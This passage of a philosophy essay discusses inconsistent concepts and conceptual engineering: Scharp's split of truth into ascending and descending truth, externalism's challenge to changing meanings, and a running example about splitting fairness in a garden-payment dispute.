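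Nichols and colleagues point out that the lack of a settled convention for "water" is usually harmless, because there is water in the Hoover Dam whether "water" refers to H2O or to whatever looks and tastes like it. But if the descriptive reading of "free" includes the demand for ultimate control, then nobody has ever acted freely on that reading, while people act freely every day on the causal reading. The two readings therefore give opposite verdicts whenever someone calls an ordinary act free.

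## If reference is secured, is there still a reason to replace the term?

Suppose deference to the city gives "fair" a single coherent reference in the town, so that a division is fair exactly when the shares match the contributions. Ann and Ben learn this and accept it. The next week they clear another garden, Ann again works three hours to Ben's one, and the neighbor hands them two fifty-pound notes. They may both still find taking one each obviously fair, and also obviously unfair to Ann.

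A word can have no coherent referent, or it can lead the people who use it toward contradicting themselves, and either defect can occur without the other. When people took their verdicts from an oracle who pretended to see a glow, "fair" referred to nothing, but nobody who followed the oracle fell into contradiction. Ann and Ben's word does refer to something, but they still feel pulled toward contradictory verdicts.

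Pinder thinks inconsistency matters because of this pull. Scharp compares constitutive principles to railroad tracks because they guide a conversation without dictating where it goes, and Pinder adds that the rails of an inconsistent concept converge. If the principles for "true" had no such influence on what people say, it would be far from obvious that their inconsistency was a problem.

Deference settles what "fair" refers to without changing the townspeople's habits, though learning about the city's usage might change them. Burge's patient gave up his mistake about arthritis as soon as his doctor corrected him, whereas people who study the liar paradox for years still feel inclined to accept T-In. Whether F1 is more like the arthritis mistake or T-In is a question about psychology. An externalist can call a lingering attachment to F1 a stubborn false belief and still think people would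 reason better with a different word.

### Ascending and descending truth

Scharp wants to replace truth only where its defect gets in the way. His main example is semantics, where theorists explain what a sentence means by giving the conditions under which it is true. If the language they are describing contains liar sentences, their theory ends up contradicting itself. So he introduces two new concepts and gives each of them one of the two troublesome rules:

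- A-In: If snow is white, then "snow is white" is ascending true, and so on for every other sentence.
- D-Out: If "snow is white" is descending true, then snow is white, and so on for every other sentence.

To see how this blocks the liar, let D be the sentence "D is not descending true". Suppose that D is descending true. Then by D-Out, D is not descending true, which contradicts the supposition. So D is not descending true, and this is D itself. With T-In we could now derive a contradiction, but descending truth has no such rule. We can conclude only, by A-In, that D is ascending true. A sentence that denies its own ascending truth also turns out to be ascending true and not descending true.

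The two concepts always agree on ordinary sentences such as "snow is white". Scharp has proved that his axioms for them are consistent. Pinder notes that Scharp does not explain what ascending truth is beyond giving the axioms, which makes the concept hard to grasp intuitively.

Eklund explains the pair by dividing between them two uses of "true": endorsing what others say and rejecting it. If you call a sentence descending true, you endorse it, because your hearers can infer the sentence by D-Out. If you deny that a sentence is ascending true, you reject it, because they can infer its negation by A-In. In classical logic, no single consistent word can serve both purposes for every sentence.

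### Splitting "fair" in the same way

F1 and F2 resemble T-In and T-Out, since F1 permits people to apply "fair" and F2 requires them to withhold it. The town could call a division "loosely fair" if the shares are either equal or in proportion to contribution, and "strictly fair" only if they are in proportion. "Loosely fair" obeys F1 and "strictly fair" obeys F2, which matches the results for truth.

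| Sentence or division | Ascending true, or loosely fair? | Descending true, or strictly fair? |
|---|---|---|
| "Snow is white" | yes | yes |
| "Snow is black" | no | no |
| "D is not descending true" | yes | no |
| Two hours each, 50 pounds each | yes | yes |
| Two hours each, 90 pounds to Ben | no | no |
| Three hours and one hour, 50 pounds each | yes | no |

Ann and Ben could now agree on a complete description of their split. It was loosely fair but not strictly fair, and neither could refute the other by quoting F1 or F2. They might then move on to a more useful question, such as whether friends should count hours.

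But they would lose the single word they used for deciding what to do. Suppose they copy the division of labor for truth, endorsing a split only if it is strictly fair and objecting to one only if it is not even loosely fair. They would then neither endorse their own split nor object to it. That is tolerable for a liar sentence, because nobody has to act on one, but Ben has to either hand over some of the money or keep it all.

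The town could decide instead that only strict fairness matters when people divide money. Ben would then owe Ann 25 pounds, and he would want to know why strict fairness should have that role rather than loose fairness. They would be quarrelling again, this time about which new word should guide them. English already has "equal" and "proportional", and "fair" mainly adds a connection with decisions.

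### Keeping a quick but dirty word

Even an inconsistent word can be worth keeping. Eklund asks whether "quick but dirty rules" that lead to contradictions in special situations are more convenient in practice than cumbersome rules that never do. T-In and T-Out are simple, while consistent alternatives need exceptions or a second word. This argument is about efficient processing, so he admits that it works best if the rules describe what goes on in speakers' minds.

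Scharp agrees about everyday life, and compares truth with Newtonian mass, which engineers sensibly still use to design bridges. He and Eklund disagree about theoretical work. Even there, Eklund is happy to use the concept now, and treats whether it would belong in a finished theory as a separate question.

This defense is weaker for "fair". A five-year-old can learn F1 and F2, which is an advantage. But liar sentences are rare outside philosophy, whereas people contribute unequally to nearly everything they do together. Rules that fail whenever one person works longer than another will fail in many of the cases where people most need an answer.

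The case for replacement doesn't have to rest on an inconsistency theory either. Eklund imagines a philosopher who rejects all talk of constitutive principles but agrees with Scharp that two words would serve the purposes of "true" better than one. Physicists replaced the concepts of everyday physics because others suited their purposes better. An externalist who thinks that F1 is simply false could likewise recommend a new word because the old one keeps bringing F1 to mind.

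Someone who replaces the term can still talk about the same property. Eklund distinguishes giving up a concept from giving up every concept that stands for the same thing. If "fair" refers to proportional division, the townspeople could say "proportional" instead and use that word to guide their decisions. Secure reference makes this replacement easier, since reformers know which property the new word should stand for.

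### Changing a concept or correcting a belief

Scharp distinguishes replacement from revision. When people revise a concept, the same concept survives with a different content. When they replace one, they leave it as it was and give some of its work to new concepts. His example of how hard it can be to tell these apart is Sally Haslanger's proposal about "woman". Haslanger suggested, for reasons of social justice, that the word should express the concept of a person whom others subordinate because of stereotypically female characteristics. Scharp finds three ways to read the proposal:

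- As a revision, it says that "woman" has expressed the concept of an adult human female, and that we should change the content of that concept.
- As a replacement, it says that we should make the word express a different concept.
- As a correction of belief, it says that the word has expressed Haslanger's concept all along, because of the role it plays in society, and that we should stop believing otherwise.

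Externalism leads to the third reading, since it allows a word to have a meaning that most of its users would reject. Scharp prefers the second reading and concedes that it gives externalism only a small role. In *How Not to Change the Subject* (2020), Haslanger notes that reformers have different aims, from introducing new theoretical vocabulary to using a social movement to change how people talk, so one reading may not fit every reform.

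Pinder (2019), in *Conceptual Engineering, Metasemantic Externalism and Speaker-Meaning*, reports that Haslanger has also used externalism to defend the counterintuitive consequences of her proposals. If a word already has the proposed meaning, the proposal may sound wrong only because people were mistaken about what they meant.

A reformer in Ann and Ben's town might tell everyone that equal splits like theirs aren't fair. If the town borrows its meaning of "fair" from a city that uses the word coherently for proportional division, she is correcting a mistake and needs evidence about the city. If the city's own principles conflict, she may be proposing a change and needs to argue that the change would be good. Her neighbors would hear the same sentence in both cases, so they might not know which kind of argument to ask for.

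### Can reformers change what a word means?

Externalism helps reformers who want to correct beliefs, but it seems to get in the way of those who want to change meanings. Koch (2018), in *The Externalist Challenge to Conceptual Engineering*, sets out the difficulty for conceptual engineering, the project of assessing and improving our concepts:

1. Externalism is true of many of the words that conceptual engineers want to change.
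2. If externalism is true of a word, it is not within our control to change the word's meaning.
3. If it is not within our control to change a word's meaning, conceptual engineering does not apply to that word.
4. So conceptual engineering does not apply to many of the words that interest conceptual engineers.

Step 2 rests on the thought that if a past act of naming or the hidden nature of a substance fixes what a word refers to, reformers can't change those facts by writing papers and persuading people. Herman Cappelen accepts steps 1 and 2. He thinks that meanings change through processes that are too messy for us to understand and that nobody has much control over. Yet he rejects step 3, saying that we "will and should keep trying". Koch doubts that this is coherent, and it does seem odd to tell people they should keep doing something whose success they can't control.

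Koch rejects step 2 instead. No individual can change a word's meaning at will, but he argues that a group can do so over a long period. He compares this to climate change, which people can influence together but not alone. As Koch, Löhr and Pinder (2023) explain in *Recent work in the theory of conceptual engineering*, speakers have to keep using the word as if it already had the new meaning, until it does. "Madagascar" came to name the island in roughly this way, though by accident.

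Deference makes this harder for the town. As long as its people mean by "fair" whatever the city means, any new usage will count as a mistake. They would have to persuade the city to change too, or stop borrowing its meaning. De Brabanter and Leclercq say that their classification of disagreements about what settles a word's meaning has concrete implications for conceptual engineering, and what reformers have to do certainly depends on what settles the meaning. To change "arthritis" they would need to convince doctors, and to change "game" they would need to change how the whole community talks. If "fair" works like "water", reformers have the least control, because the nature of fairness won't change when people agree to talk differently.

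Some philosophers doubt that reformers need to change meanings. Riggs (2019), in *Conceptual Engineers Shouldn't Worry About Semantic Externalism*, imagines that Richard Rorty persuades everyone to use "justified" for whatever people can defend to their peers, and that better theories result. If the official meaning turned out not to have changed, Rorty would have no reason to be disappointed. Jennifer Nado imagines a God of Semantics who announces that "marriage" refers only to partnerships between a man and a woman because of how the word began, and that no amount of new usage can change this. She thinks reformers would still urge people to classify same-sex partnerships with opposite-sex ones.

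Riggs and Nado seem right about what most reformers want, but truth matters too. If "fair" still referred to equal division, people who divided everything by contribution and called the result "fair" would be saying something false, however well the arrangement worked. That would give them a reason to find another word.

Pinder's solution is to distinguish what a word means in a language from what a speaker means by it on a particular occasion. A soccer pundit might say she will call people "statisticians" if they never play but know all the numbers and rules, and then argue that former players make better referees than statisticians. If her audience understands her, she has succeeded, whatever "statistician" means in English. Max Deutsch (2020) thinks reforms of this kind are trivial to carry out but have very little value, and that nobody knows how to reform what a word means in a language.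 He doesn't blame externalism for the difficulty.

Deutsch is too harsh about technical terms, since a good definition can be valuable even if it was easy to introduce. His complaint has more force for value terms. If Ben announces that he will use "fair" to mean equal, Ann will understand him, but she will still want to know whether their split was fair in the sense they were arguing about.

### Can Scharp stipulate his new concepts?

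Pinder argues that Scharp's account of concepts conflicts with his plan to replace the concept of truth. On Scharp's test, a principle is constitutive of a word only if denying it would make hearers wonder what the speaker meant. How hearers would react is an empirical question, so nobody can settle it by stipulation. Yet Scharp has to stipulate that A-In and his other axioms are constitutive of the new concepts, since otherwise he can't be sure that the concepts are consistent.

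Scharp could resolve to ask what people mean whenever they deny one of his axioms, but he can't be sure he always would. He could also try to train everyone else to react the right way, but Pinder thinks this is almost impossible and the wrong measure of success. If linguists took up "ascending true" and "descending true" and tried to follow the axioms, but just corrected each other's slips, Scharp's project would have been a great success, yet by his test they wouldn't be using his concepts.

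Pinder suggests treating concepts as collections of principles that exist whether or not anyone uses them. On his account, words can express concepts in two ways: "true" expresses an inconsistent concept because of how people react in conversation, while "ascending true" expresses Scharp's new concept because its users intend to follow his definition. Reformers such as Haslanger, who also diagnose a defect in an existing concept and stipulate a better one, could adopt a similar account.

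The solution works, but the town might have trouble with its new vocabulary. Even people who had carefully defined "strictly fair" might keep drawing the old conclusions from the "fair" in it out of habit. *Conceptual control* draws on experiments about words with several related senses and identifies a gap in people's control over "stereotypical enrichment", in which they fill in details that typically go with a word. A completely unfamiliar word would carry fewer old associations, but people might not care whether it applied to what they did.

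### Reform after error theory, and without it

Peter Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986) offers a reform of moral language. Roughly, he proposed that an act is right if we would approve of it when fully informed and counting everyone's interests equally. He allowed this definition to depart somewhat from what people already mean. McPherson and Plunkett note in *After Metaethics* (2025) that philosophers commonly treat Railton's account as a rival to theories of what moral words actually mean, although it is partly a proposal to change what those words mean. Moore argued that we can always sensibly ask whether what fits a definition is good. His argument has less force against such a proposal, because Railton doesn't have to show that his definition captures what people already meant.

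For the town, the definition might be that a division is fair if everyone involved would approve of it under those conditions. This definition mentions neither equal shares nor contributions, so people could investigate F1 and F2 without assuming that either is true. But if Ann and Ben would still disagree when fully informed and impartial, there might be no fair way to divide their 100 pounds.

Reform seems most pressing for error theorists, who think that nothing is right or wrong. McPherson and Plunkett divide error theorists' options into abandoning moral talk, keeping it because it helps people deliberate and coordinate, and reforming or replacing it. Richard Joyce, for example, recommends a kind of fictionalism. People who discovered that their oracle had been guessing would have similar options. They could stop calling divisions fair, carry on as before, or start using "fair" for divisions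 that leave people willing to work together again.

McPherson and Plunkett argue that the question of whether to abandon, retain or reform moral words can arise on any theory of moral language, including one on which the words refer. We first decide what we want moral words to do, then find out whether our actual words do it. If they don't, all three options are open. For example, if Ann means by "fair" what people in the city mean, and Ben means what people in the port mean, each word may refer and neither may be inconsistent, but Ann and Ben can't contradict each other about fairness. If it is important that they can, they have a reason to adopt a word with a shared meaning. McPherson and Plunkett describe a similar reform for moral words that turn out to describe each speaker's own attitudes. They also think that a reformed concept may preserve the old topic, as physicists who gave up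 Newton's concept of mass arguably still talk about mass.

A mismatch between what a word refers to and what people want it to refer to is not always a reason to abandon the word. In *On What Matters in Assessing Concepts*, Kazankov (2025) argues that people should abandon a word only under fairly demanding conditions, and he defends keeping "democracy" against Cappelen's argument for abandoning it. If the townspeople learned that their borrowed word meant proportional division, but decided on reflection that they wanted it to mean equal division, they could first try to change its meaning over time, as Koch describes.

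They would also need standards for choosing among possible reforms. Scharp wonders whether moral considerations are the wrong kind of reason for changing a concept, as the promise of heaven is the wrong kind of reason for believing in God. He leans toward permitting them, because changing a concept is an action, not a belief. McPherson and Plunkett think that reformers should use standards with real authority, unlike the rules of a child's treehouse club. If there are no such standards, as some error theorists believe, the best defense of any standard may be that it is justified by its own criteria. The town could have this problem even if the error theorists are wrong. If it had to choose fairly between reforms, Ben might want everyone to have an equal vote, and Ann might want more votes for those who do more work.
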